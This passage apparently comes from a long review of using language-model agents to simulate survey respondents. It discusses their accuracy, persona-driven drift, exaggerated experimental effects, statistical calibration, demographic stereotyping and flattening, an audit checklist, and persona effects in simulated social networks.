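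| What the prompt contains | Exact matches | Distance from real distribution | Agreement on groups of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 47.8% | 0.530 | 0.011 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Background, a summary of past answers, and the most relevant of those answers | 53.1% | 0.306 | 0.000 |

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The fullest persona reduced it by 42% but raised exact matches by only about five points.

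Shuffling the personas would probably lower the number of exact matches, but it wouldn't change the pooled answers. The distribution can therefore improve simply because the model receives 500 different prompts instead of the same prompt 500 times.

Market researchers often want to divide people into types, and the last column of the table shows how well the agents reproduce the types found among real people. Jia and colleagues sorted the real respondents into groups with similar answers, did the same with the agents, and compared the two groupings. A score of 1 means identical groups, and a score near 0 means no more agreement than chance. The best of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.133, and most scored approximately zero. A company that sorted these agents into customer types would get groups with almost no connection to the real ones.

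The agents did best on questions that most people answer the same way, and for people who give common answers. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, reports a similar pattern across 20 datasets from many countries, covering topics from moral dilemmas to economic choices. The best model tested scored 40.80 out of 100. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Models had particular trouble simulating specific demographic groups.

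Larger models scored higher in SimBench, but letting a model reason for longer didn't help. The scores also had a correlation of 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. This is some reason to expect newer models to simulate people better. However, the trade-off on questions that divide opinion may remain, and people usually commission polls on such questions.

### When a model supplies the details

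Many simulated populations contain few real answers, so a language model has to supply most of each persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They began with 1,000 people per American state, drawn from census data, and made four versions of each persona:

1. The first version has only age, sex, race and state, with nothing written by a model.
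2. In the second, a model adds facts such as education, income and occupation, choosing from the census categories where it can.
3. The third also has opinions, political affiliation, personality scores and habits.
4. The fourth is a free description in prose, which the model writes from the original census facts.

Li and colleagues used six open models to generate about a million personas, then had the personas vote in the 2024 presidential election. In the run they show in detail, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes. Personas containing only census facts came closest to the real result. As the model wrote more of each persona, the vote moved further to the left, until every state voted Democratic.

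The drift also appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were presumably in the model's training data. It appeared again when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Each invented detail may be plausible for the person it describes, but if a model leans the same way every time it guesses, the errors add up across the population instead of cancelling out.

The personas also drifted on other topics. For example, as personas included more model-written content, the simulated people became keener on expensive, environmentally friendly cars. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare these with, so they could show that the way personas are written changes the answers, but not which version is most accurate.

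Personas can also be built from records of what people did, which might seem safer than relying on a model's imagination. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read people's film reviews or shopping histories, describe each person, and guess 11 attributes, including age, religion and party. To simulate Democrats, for example, they used the 30 personas that the model had most confidently labelled as Democrats. They compared the results with those from a prompt that stated only that attribute.

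When the prompt gave only a single attribute, about 15% of the simulated answers to the General Social Survey were in the wrong category. This rose to 16% with shopping histories and 17% with film reviews, and it was also 17% with no information about the group. Personas built from outside sources did slightly better than the simple prompts in two of the five surveys and worse in the other three.

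Lee and colleagues attribute much of the problem to wrong guesses about who the shoppers and reviewers were. Results improved substantially when they grouped the personas by people's true demographics. Personas built from some of the target survey's answers predicted the remaining answers better as the number of known answers grew, with especially large gains for small groups. A supermarket building agents from loyalty-card records should therefore ask customers their age and education instead of having a model guess.

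### Whether opinions and traits go together as they do in people

Relations between answers are the hardest thing to judge by eye, because each answer may look reasonable on its own. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, tested these relations by repeating a 2004 study in which the psychologists Ashton, Lee and Goldberg had 310 people rate how accurately each of 1,710 adjectives described them. The psychologists then used factor analysis, which finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. The six groups they found became the HEXACO model of personality: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

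Mercer and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute had GPT-4 write 310 short biographies, with occupations in roughly the same proportions as in the census of England and Wales. GPT-4 then took the role of each person and rated all the adjectives.

With six factors, three groups of words were coherent and resembled honesty, extraversion and agreeableness, though mostly through their opposites: dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness. The other three groups were incoherent, and none resembled emotionality or conscientiousness until the researchers allowed a seventh factor. Even the closest resemblance was loose, scoring 0.15 on a measure of overlap between the agents' most important words and those from 2004, where 1 is a perfect match.

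The agents were also too consistent. The strongest link between an adjective and its factor was 0.91, compared with 0.66 among people. All 310 agents gave the same rating to seven of the adjectives, including "sadistic", "lewd" and "illiterate", probably because of the model's safety training.

These results come from an old model and from characters that the model made up. About two thirds of the agents were male, whereas about two thirds of the people in 2004 were female, which may explain some of the difference. Real interviews and survey answers would probably help, since in the 1,052-person study they removed about 60% of the excess correlation between survey questions. Researchers would still need to compare the agents with real people before drawing conclusions about the structure of personality or opinion.

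### Experiments

Companies and social scientists often want to know the effect of changing something, such as a price or a message. They can test this by showing one version to half of the agents and another version to the rest. An error that shifts both halves equally doesn't change the difference between them, so agents might predict the effect of a change even when they get the percentages for each version wrong.

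The way a test scores such effects can hide a serious problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built a benchmark called SP-ABCBench from 15 studies of people, with separate tests for attitudes, for behaviour in experiments, and for relations between measures. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger ones were not reliably better. In the behaviour tests, the score depends on the ratio between the two versions. If 70% of agents reveal something private in one version and 50% in the other, the ratio is 1.4:

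score = 50 + 50 × ln(ratio) / ln(100) = 50 + 50 × 0.34 / 4.61 ≈ 54

Agents that show no effect have a ratio of 1 and still score 50. The formula also leaves out the size of the effect in people, so a larger effect in the right direction always scores higher, up to a ratio of 100. Some set-ups scored above 95, which requires a ratio of at least 63. Those agents may have reacted far more strongly than any human group would.

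In the 1,052-person study, Park and colleagues had the participants and all the agents take part in five previously published experiments. Four of these had a clear effect on people, and this kind of exaggeration appears in all four. They measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A d of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. The last column gives the results of the original simulations with GPT-4o, and the other agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5.

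| Original study and topic | People | Demographics-only agents | Interview-based agents | Interview-based agents, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames and Fiske: intent and blame for harm | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Cooney and colleagues: fairness and emotional reactions | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.84 | 1.34 |
| Halevy and Halali: intervening in a conflict | 0.90 | 7.38 | 4.70 | 2.99 |
| Rai and colleagues: harming dehumanized people | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
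| Schilke and colleagues: power and trust | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.73 | 2.97 |

Like the participants, interview-based agents showed a statistically significant effect in four experiments and none in the study by Rai and colleagues. Demographics-only agents showed a significant effect in that study too, and survey-based agents showed one in the opposite direction.

The agents' effect sizes were far too large. In the experiment on power and trust, the effect was 0.33 in people and 2.97 in the GPT-4o agents, nine times as large. Across the five experiments, effects in the current interview-based agents were typically about five times as large as in people. Over a third of the exaggeration arose because the agents' responses varied too little, which lowers the standard deviation and so raises d. The rest came from larger differences between the average responses to the two versions of each experiment.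 The most extreme effect was 32.37, in the demographics-only agents. All 513 agents in one version made the choice in question, compared with only 1 of 539 in the other.

Researchers who use agents to plan a real experiment may recruit too few people if the agents exaggerate the effect. An 80% chance of detecting an effect requires roughly 16/d² people per version, where d is the standardized effect size, so an estimate five times too large makes the sample 25 times too small. In the experiment on power and trust, a researcher would need 145 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the real effect, but would plan for only 7 based on the interview-based agents. With 7, the chance would be only about one in ten.

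Agents might still be useful for ranking changes from most to least effective. The 2024 version of the study supported this with a correlation of 0.98 between effect sizes in people and in interview-based agents. But that figure relied on an effect of 9.45 in Ames and Fiske's experiment, more than ten times the size of any other, and a single extreme point can produce a near-perfect correlation almost by itself. Park and colleagues have since corrected the effect to 0.41, which lowers the correlation for the GPT-4o agents to 0.68.

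For the current interview-based agents, the correlation is 0.91, but with only five experiments the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.99. Without the experiment by Halevy and Halali, which had the largest effect in people, the correlation would be 0.70. The three medium effects were almost equal in people, at 0.33 to 0.41, but ranged from 0.93 to 2.84 in the agents. Of these three, the effect that was largest in people was smallest in the agents. Simulations with these agents could distinguish a large effect from none, but these results don't show that they could distinguish between the effects of two fairly similar messages.

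Results from larger collections of experiments are also mixed. Hullman and colleagues review two such collections, one by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments and one by Hewitt and colleagues covering 70 survey experiments. The correlation between simulated and human effects was roughly 0.85 in one collection and 0.5 in the other, and the models exaggerated the effects in both. In Cui and colleagues' study, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. A significant result in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the effect exists.

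The agents were even worse at predicting who responds most. Park and colleagues made 30 comparisons between subgroups, such as women and men or liberals and conservatives, to see whether an experiment affected one more than the other. Among people, 2 of the 30 differences were statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Interview-based agents showed 10, and 8 of those did not appear in the human data. Some of the 8 may be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect, but these results are not a sound basis for a company to target its customers.

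Training can reduce the exaggeration. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers to the same experiments, and its typical effect was then the right size. Even so, it predicted no effect in one experiment where people showed one, and double the human effect in another. Training also required human results from each experiment, so this approach offers little help with an experiment nobody has run.

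### Correcting the agents with real answers

Researchers often check agents against people on some questions and then trust the agents' answers to similar ones. Hullman and colleagues think this is reasonable for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of several designs to test on people. But good results on earlier questions can't rule out a systematic error on the next one. For research meant to confirm a hypothesis, they recommend statistical calibration, which combines the agents' answers with answers to the same question from a smaller group of people.

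Suppose a researcher asks 400 randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question and also has agents of all 400. Another 10,000 agents represent other people from the same population. Of the 400 people, 50% say yes, compared with 58% of their own agents and 60% of the other agents. A standard way to combine these numbers is:

calibrated estimate = people's average + w × (other agents' average − average of the 400 people's agents)

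If the weight w is 1, the estimate is 50 + (60 − 58) = 52%. The agents say yes too often, but presumably in both groups, so the subtraction removes that error. The remaining two points are an estimate of how the 400 people happen to differ from the wider population.

The weight matters because inaccurate agents add noise. If the agents in this example match 70% of individual answers, a weight of 1 makes the result only as precise as a poll of about 330 people, and the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the agents. The best weight is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 50.8% with the precision of a poll of about 475 people, so the 10,000 agents add as much precision as about 75 extra respondents.

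The benefit depends on how well the agents predict differences between individuals, even though the goal is a figure for the whole population. If the correlation between agents' and people's answers is 0.2, about the average in the Columbia University studies of digital twins, the 400 answers give an estimate about as precise as 416 would without the agents. Agents with shuffled personas would add nothing, even if their overall percentages were realistic. Hullman and colleagues similarly warn that the gains may be modest when human behaviour varies a lot.

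Calibration also requires the people surveyed to be a random sample of the population that the other agents represent. If only the politically engaged respond, the correction may be wrong for everyone else. The researcher has to use the same model, prompt and question wording for both groups of agents, and keep the 400 people's answers out of the personas. Hullman and colleagues also assume that observations are independent, which would not hold if the agents had discussed the question with one another.

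Above all, calibration requires some real answers to each new question. It therefore cannot be used for some of the most ambitious proposals Hullman and colleagues describe, such as simulating how people in the past would have answered a question nobody asked them.

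## How demographic attributes turn into stereotypes

Calibration can correct the overall percentage but still leave the simulated answers of particular groups badly wrong. The risk is greatest when a persona contains little more than a few labels, such as race or political party.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments about computers and electronics. Its comments as "a person" were about computers, but its comments as "a nonbinary person" were mostly about identity and LGBTQ+ activism. A real nonbinary person commenting in the same forum would presumably write about computers too.

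The prompts differ by one word, so the model's associations with that word must account for the difference. The stereotype develops in steps:

1. The label is the only thing that sets this agent apart from any other. The prompt doesn't mention a job, a hobby or a broken laptop.
2. The model fills the gap with whatever its training text associates with the label. People mostly mention someone's gender identity, race or disability when it is relevant to what they are writing. A nonbinary person asking for help with a laptop rarely mentions being nonbinary, so the model has little chance to connect such posts with the label.
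3. The label stays in the prompt for every question, so the same associations colour answers to which it should make no difference.

Giving a model an identity can affect more than its opinions. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias Runs Deep* that it also changed how well the model did on reasoning tasks. Differences of opinion between groups can't explain that result, because a logic problem has the same answer whoever solves it.

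Four kinds of harm can follow, and each needs its own measure:

| Harm | What goes wrong | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature | The answer exaggerates what is thought typical of the group | The answer's wording with what the model writes about the topic alone and about the group alone |
| Flattening | Members of the group answer too much alike | The variety of simulated answers with the variety among real members |
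| Speaking as an outsider | The answer resembles what other people think the group would say | The answer with members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations |
| Unequal accuracy | Agents match some groups' answers less often than others' | Accuracy in each group with accuracy in the rest |

Agents can show one of these without the others. For example, a hundred agents that all give the same bland answer are flat, but they aren't caricatures.

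### Measuring caricature

Myra Cheng, who worked on *CoMPosT*, also worked on *Marked Personas* (2023), an earlier method for finding stereotypes in the descriptions that models write. The name comes from linguistics, where a marked form departs from an assumed default, as "woman doctor" does from "doctor". A model first describes imagined members of marked groups and of unmarked ones, such as white people or men. Software then picks out the words that distinguish the marked group's descriptions. If descriptions of Hispanic women often mentioned family and descriptions of white men didn't, it would pick out "family".

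Descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained more stereotypes than descriptions that people wrote from the same prompts. Listing the distinctive words in such descriptions can help identify stereotypes, but someone still has to read the list because a distinctive word isn't always a stereotype. This method is most useful to builders who have a model write biographies, because they can find problems before the agents answer any questions.

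*CoMPosT* applies to the answers themselves:

1. The model writes 100 answers with both the persona and the topic in the prompt, 100 with the topic but only "a person" as the persona, and 100 with the persona but no topic.
2. Software called a classifier learns to tell the answers being tested from the topic-only answers, using 80% of them, and then sorts the remaining 20%. If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference and there is no caricature.
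3. The software finds the words that distinguish the persona-only answers from the topic-only ones. It uses embeddings of the sentences containing those words to define a scale that runs from the topic to the persona, then finds the average position of each set of answers on it.

The score shows how far the tested answers have moved towards the persona:

exaggeration = (tested answers − topic-only answers) / (persona-only answers − topic-only answers)

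Suppose the topic-only answers average −0.2 on the scale, the persona-only answers 0.3 and the tested answers 0.1. The tested answers are 0.3 above the topic-only average and the persona-only answers are 0.5 above it, so the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This means the tested answers are 60% of the way from a comment on the topic to a generic description of the group.

The classifier's result isn't enough by itself to show caricature, because groups may well differ in what they say about abortion or policing. A difference is a caricature when it consists of what the model would have written about the group whatever the topic.

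Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas with GPT-4. A classifier could distinguish the text generated for every persona from the text generated for "a person", with over 95% accuracy in simulated interviews. In forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The top five in interviews were the same, except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so asking narrower questions may reduce it.

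The method can miss stereotypes. "Woman" had one of the lowest exaggeration scores, yet when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic in the prompt, one comment praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier. The comparison also involves no real people, so it can't show how often conservatives bring up politics in a conversation about health. A high score is therefore a reason to check the simulation against human answers.

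### Outsiders' versions and missing variety

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 Americans for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, which studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered from the perspective of someone with each identity "living in America".

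Six measures compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers. One of them checks whether each model answer is closer to the most similar answer by a real member or to the most similar imitation. With four models and six measures, each question gives 24 comparisons.

When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. The models showed no such pattern in tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

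When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person might well imagine that impaired vision shapes someone's views on immigration policy this way. Wang and colleagues suspect that this problem is worst for groups that outsiders write about more than members do. White people rarely mention being White, while people with disabilities are often discussed by others.

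The same study measured flattening by comparing how much the answers varied. Nearly every model's answers varied less than those of real group members, for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers converted the open-ended answers to a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points. Simulated non-binary people kept describing the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they".

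Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards models for predicting likely text. This can be only part of the explanation, because a model that learned perfectly from such training would reproduce the full range of answers, with rare answers appearing rarely. Later training to follow instructions probably narrows the range more, as Moon and colleagues' comparison of base models and chatbots suggests. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested had received this later training.

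Newer models and richer personas have not removed the problem. In the Columbia University studies of digital twins by Peng and colleagues, the agents' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

The overall spread of answers can also hide flattening within groups. If every simulated Democrat answers 1 and every simulated Republican answers 5, the answers vary more than real people's would, but no two members of the same party disagree. Researchers should therefore calculate the standard deviation separately for each group.

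### Unequal accuracy

In the 2024 version of the 1,052-person study, Park and colleagues reported that interviews made accuracy more equal across groups. On the General Social Survey, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 12.35 points for demographics-only agents and 7.85 for interview-based agents. For racial groups, the gap was 3.33 points with demographics only and 2.08 with interviews.

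The current version, with Claude Opus 5.5, gives different results. The last column shows the equivalent gap in how consistently participants repeated their own answers after two weeks.

| Gap in points | Demographics only | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
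| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Interviews now reduce the ideological gap by only one point, which is not statistically significant, and they widen the racial gap. Survey answers reduce the ideological gap, and both interviews and survey answers reduce the educational gap. The earlier figures therefore only weakly support claims that interviews make agents fairer in general.

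Equal accuracy across demographic groups is also the wrong target. Participants without a high school degree and those with household incomes under $10,000 were the hardest to predict, but they also changed their own answers most when asked again. Some of the accuracy gap may come from less settled opinions, careless answers or unclear questions, which a better persona can't fix.

Peng and colleagues likewise found higher accuracy for people with more education and income. They also found higher accuracy for political moderates, whereas Park and colleagues' interview-based agents did worst with moderates. Different scoring methods may explain this discrepancy. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which favours people who choose the middle of a scale, while Park and colleagues mostly counted exact matches.

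A smaller gap doesn't prove that agents rely less on stereotypes, because the gap measures only the difference in accuracy between groups. Suppose that 60% of liberals and 60% of conservatives hold their side's usual view on a question. Agents that always give the usual view will match 60% of each group, so the gap is zero even though every agent's answer is a stereotype. If better personas then raise the match to 75% for liberals and 70% for conservatives, the gap grows to five points while accuracy improves for both groups. Something similar happened with race in the table above. Demographics-only agents had the smallest gap, but their overall accuracy was nine points lower than that of interview-based agents.

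In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) looked for unequal performance in Bangladesh. They gave seven models eight personas, each based on a political party, a religion or a gender, and asked them about topics such as the 1971 war, religious violence and women's legal rights. People who identified with each persona answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators then judged whether each answer was complete.

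About 87% of the human answers passed, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, the worst. Jamba passed only 25% of the time when playing a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 26.7% when playing a Buddhist, while the lowest human score for any persona was 75%. The models also did consistently worse when playing women.

Prama and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the figures don't measure whether an answer matched the group's views, so a fluent stereotype could pass while a short, sincere answer failed. The prompt, based on one by Gupta and colleagues, also told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". That wording could lead a model to guess how much a Bangladeshi woman knows, so some of the incomplete answers may have come from the model following the instruction.

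In the study's comparison of tone, the models used words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often than people did, and "violence" and "corruption" less often. A researcher using these agents to study political conflict in Bangladesh would miss much of it.

### When groups really do differ

Groups do have different opinions, and agents should reproduce those differences. If simulated Democrats and Republicans gave the same answers about gun control, the simulation would be wrong. A difference between simulated groups therefore doesn't by itself show a stereotype. Researchers have to compare its size with the difference between the real groups.

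In this invented example, 500 Democrats, 500 Republicans and their agents answer four questions. The figures are the percentages who say yes.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats' agents | Republicans' agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government spend more on health? | 75 | 45 | 78 | 46 | Real difference, about the right size |
| Are the courts too lenient? | 50 | 70 | 15 | 92 | Real difference, exaggerated |
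| Can most people be trusted? | 38 | 36 | 60 | 30 | Invented difference |
| Have you heard a lot about last month's strike? | 55 | 35 | 44 | 42 | Real difference, missing |

On the question about the courts, the parties differ by 20 points and their agents by 77, nearly four times as much. Dividing one gap by the other works well here, but it is misleading for the trust question, where the parties themselves differ by only two points. With 500 people in each party, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points, so the parties may not actually differ on trust. Reporting both gaps with their margins of error is better than relying on a ratio.

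The last row matters because the error doesn't always go in the same direction. In Morris and colleagues' simulated poll, the party results were too close to an even split, but in the 1,052-person study, the attitudes of agents given only demographics were too closely tied to ideology. At the average correlations in that study, ideology would account for about 7% of the variation in people's answers to a question and 32% of the variation in the agents' answers. Exaggerated partisanship can also distort simulations of social networks.

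Even a gap of the right size doesn't show that the agents can identify the Republicans who disagree with their party.

### What helps, and how much

Using richer personal data is the best-supported way to reduce stereotyping, though the results depend on the data. Park and colleagues checked whether agents' answers agreed more often with those of the people they were based on or with those of agents given only the same people's demographics. An agent that mostly repeats the demographics-only answers is representing the person's demographic group rather than the person.

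| Persona | Agreement with the person | Agreement with the demographics-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph the person wrote | 60% | 75% |
| Survey answers | 69% | 72% |
| Interview | 69% | 72% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 69% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the agents. People answer somewhat unpredictably, so even an ideal agent might agree with another prediction more often than with the person. On answers that people gave both times, the survey-based and interview-based agents agreed with the person 1.5 points more often than with the other prediction, and agents with both kinds of data did so 7.6 points more often. Agents built from a self-written paragraph still clearly failed, and they had the largest ideological accuracy gap, at 10.3 points. A few sentences of personal detail may therefore do nothing to reduce stereotyping.

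The Columbia agents did much worse despite their long personas. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers were on average 0.13 away from those of demographics-only agents and 0.25 away from people's. The model may have relied more on demographics because their personas were less closely related to the questions.

Training agents on other people's answers to the target questions, where those answers exist, also reduces exaggeration. In the 1,052-person study, this training lowered the average correlation between attitudes and ideology from 0.57 to 0.43 for agents given only demographics, and from 0.38 to 0.32 for agents given interviews and survey answers.

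Replacing a demographic label with a name takes far less work. Authors' names appear next to what they write more often than their race does, so a name may lead the model towards text by members of a group instead of text about them. Wang and colleagues tested two names for each of four groups, such as "Darnell Pierre" in place of "a Black man". The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of real members, though Llama-2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. They can't indicate a disability or a non-binary identity, two of the cases where the models did worst, and they may add associations with class or region.

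Leaving out an attribute is sensible when the question doesn't need it. Wang and colleagues tested this on tasks that call for a wide range of ideas, such as brainstorming an app's possible harms. In three of the four models, short invented personas with details such as a favourite meal or a cat's name produced more variety than race, gender, age or disability. In the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. The demographic labels also affected the style of the answers. GPT-4 opened some replies with "Hey sis" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man.

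Omitting an attribute is less effective when the rest of the persona reveals it. Park and colleagues' interview-based agents reported their source persons' party almost exactly as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later, as expected, since the interview covers politics. Omitting a relevant attribute can also reduce accuracy. The simplest way to decide is to run the held-out questions with and without the attribute, and keep it only if it improves accuracy without exaggerating the differences between groups.

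Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each next word more random, did little to reduce flattening. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4, where it began to write nonsense. At 1.4, its answers matched people's for the first time on one measure of variety, the share of unusual words, but still fell short on the other three. More randomness may also make copies of individuals worse, since random variation doesn't make an agent more like the person it copies. Peng and colleagues got their best overall results at a temperature of 0, with a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.20 at their usual setting of 0.7.

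### An audit for a set of agents

Published studies often leave out the information needed to judge these problems. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues) reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Gender appeared in 25 of the studies, but disability in only five and sexual orientation in three, so good results for the commonly studied groups are little evidence of how well personas represent other groups.

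The following audit requires real answers from members of each group, ideally at least 100 per group, and an agent for each of those people. Some of the people should answer the questions again after two weeks.

1. Write down the intended use, the population, the attributes in the persona and the source of each one. Batzner and colleagues include all of these in their checklist for persona studies. Remove any attribute that nobody can justify.
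2. Choose the groups and the held-out questions before looking at any results. Include questions on which the groups really differ and questions on which they don't.
3. Run the questions with the full persona, with demographics only and with no persona.
4. Copy the personas, change one label, such as race, and ask the questions again. Also run the unchanged personas twice, because some answers change by chance. In the 1,052-person study, agents repeated about 95% of their survey answers in a second run. If 5% of answers change in a plain rerun and 15% change with the label, the label probably accounts for about ten points. On questions where the real groups don't differ, it should account for almost none.
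5. Compare the gaps between simulated groups with the real gaps, question by question, and mark each as about right, exaggerated, invented or missing.
6. Within each group, divide the standard deviation of the agents' answers by that of the people's answers. A result well below 1 indicates flattening.
7. Take the answers that people gave both times, and count how often the full agents agree with the person and how often with the demographics-only agent. If agreement with the demographics-only agent is higher, the extra data isn't doing its job.
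8. Calculate accuracy for each group and compare it with how consistently that group's members repeat their own answers. Look at the accuracy of every group as well as the gap between the best and the worst.
9. If the agents will write or talk, score a sample of their text with the *CoMPosT* procedure. Then have members of the group answer the same questions, have outsiders imitate them, and check which set the agents' answers resemble more.

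A builder who has no human answers can still do steps 1, 3 and 4 and the first half of step 9. These steps can show that a label has a suspiciously large effect, but not whether real people differ in the same way.

If the agents fail for one group, the builder shouldn't rely on the overall score when deciding whether to use them. The builder can ask real members of that group instead, or leave the group out of the simulation and say so in the results. Adding more agents with the same label would only repeat the stereotype.

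## What happens when the simulated people interact

Most of the tests so far end when an agent answers. In a social simulation, that answer becomes part of other agents' prompts. For example, one agent's post appears in another's feed, and the second agent decides whether to share it and whom to follow. The 25 agents in Smallville influenced one another in this way, and researchers now use larger simulations to study polarization, cooperation and the design of social media. In these simulations, an error that would have changed one survey answer can affect what hundreds of agents see and do next.

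Too little variety among agents can change the outcome for the whole group. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once enough others have joined. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If 100 agents instead all have the people's average threshold of 49.5, none of them starts protesting.

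### From survey answers to love and hate

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) studied how the wording of personas affects a simulated social network. They turned respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies into short sentences addressed to the model. Their example persona is a 32-year-old data analyst from California who voted for Joe Biden, is a strong Democrat but only slightly liberal, worries about health care and likes wine tasting.

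Some sentences in the personas came from "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate parties, people and organizations from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). As in earlier simulations, a rating of 10 or below became "You hate", and a rating of 90 or above became "You love". If Carol rated journalists at 10 and scientists at 90, her persona would include "You hate journalists" and "You love scientists". If Dan rated journalists at 15, his persona would include nothing about them. The rule therefore exaggerates some feelings and leaves out others before any agents meet.

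In the main runs, 500 agents running on GPT-4o mini used a Twitter-like platform for 5,000 steps, or about ten turns each. The researchers repeated every set-up with ten random seeds. At each step:

1. An agent reads ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five that an algorithm selects, favouring authors from the opposing party.
2. It reposts one of them, shares a news headline with a comment, or does nothing.
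3. If it reposts, it sees the author's follower count and public biography, and decides whether to follow the author.

A model writes the biography from the persona, in at most 140 characters. The full persona stays private, but it is in the prompt for every decision its agent makes.

### Removing the politics one layer at a time

Michailidis and colleagues removed the love and hate lists first, then the sentence about party identity, and finally the 2020 vote. They kept each person's ideology, most important political problems, demographics and interests, so the Californian was still slightly liberal in the shortest version.

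The agents answered a questionnaire before they interacted. One measure was the party feeling gap, a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50.

| Persona | Party feeling gap | View of the other party's character | Ties between parties on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points above the survey | Almost uniformly negative | Almost none |
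| Without love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Almost unchanged | Almost none |
| Also without party identity | Below the survey | Less negative | Near the real-world figure for Republicans |
| Also without 2020 vote | Below the survey | Less negative | Near the real-world figure for Democrats |

With the full persona, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate lists corrected the gap in thermometer ratings but hardly changed these judgements. A builder who checked only the ratings would have accepted the reduced persona and ended up with a simulated society in which almost nobody follows anyone from the other party.

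When the researchers removed the political sentences from only the public biographies, little changed. An agent's own instructions seem to matter more than what it reads about others. But the biographies may still have revealed people's politics, because the model wrote them from personas that included ideology.

The real-world figures come from two studies of Twitter. Among American state legislators, 21.5% of ties crossed party lines. Among users who followed politicians during the 2012 election, the cross-party figures were 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives. Neither group is typical of social media users, and Michailidis and colleagues treat the figures as rough benchmarks.

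No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks. In the versions where Democratic agents followed enough Republicans, the feeling gap was too small. In the questionnaire, 46.0% of Democratic agents with the shortest persona said they would follow someone from the other party, compared with 22.4% of Republican agents. The 2012 data also show liberals as more open, but a field experiment on Twitter found that members of both parties preferred their own side equally. The researchers therefore use the ablations to measure how much the results depend on the persona, and advise against using them to search for the "correct" one, because a builder could keep deleting sentences until one number looked right.

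### Measuring segregation with the E-I index

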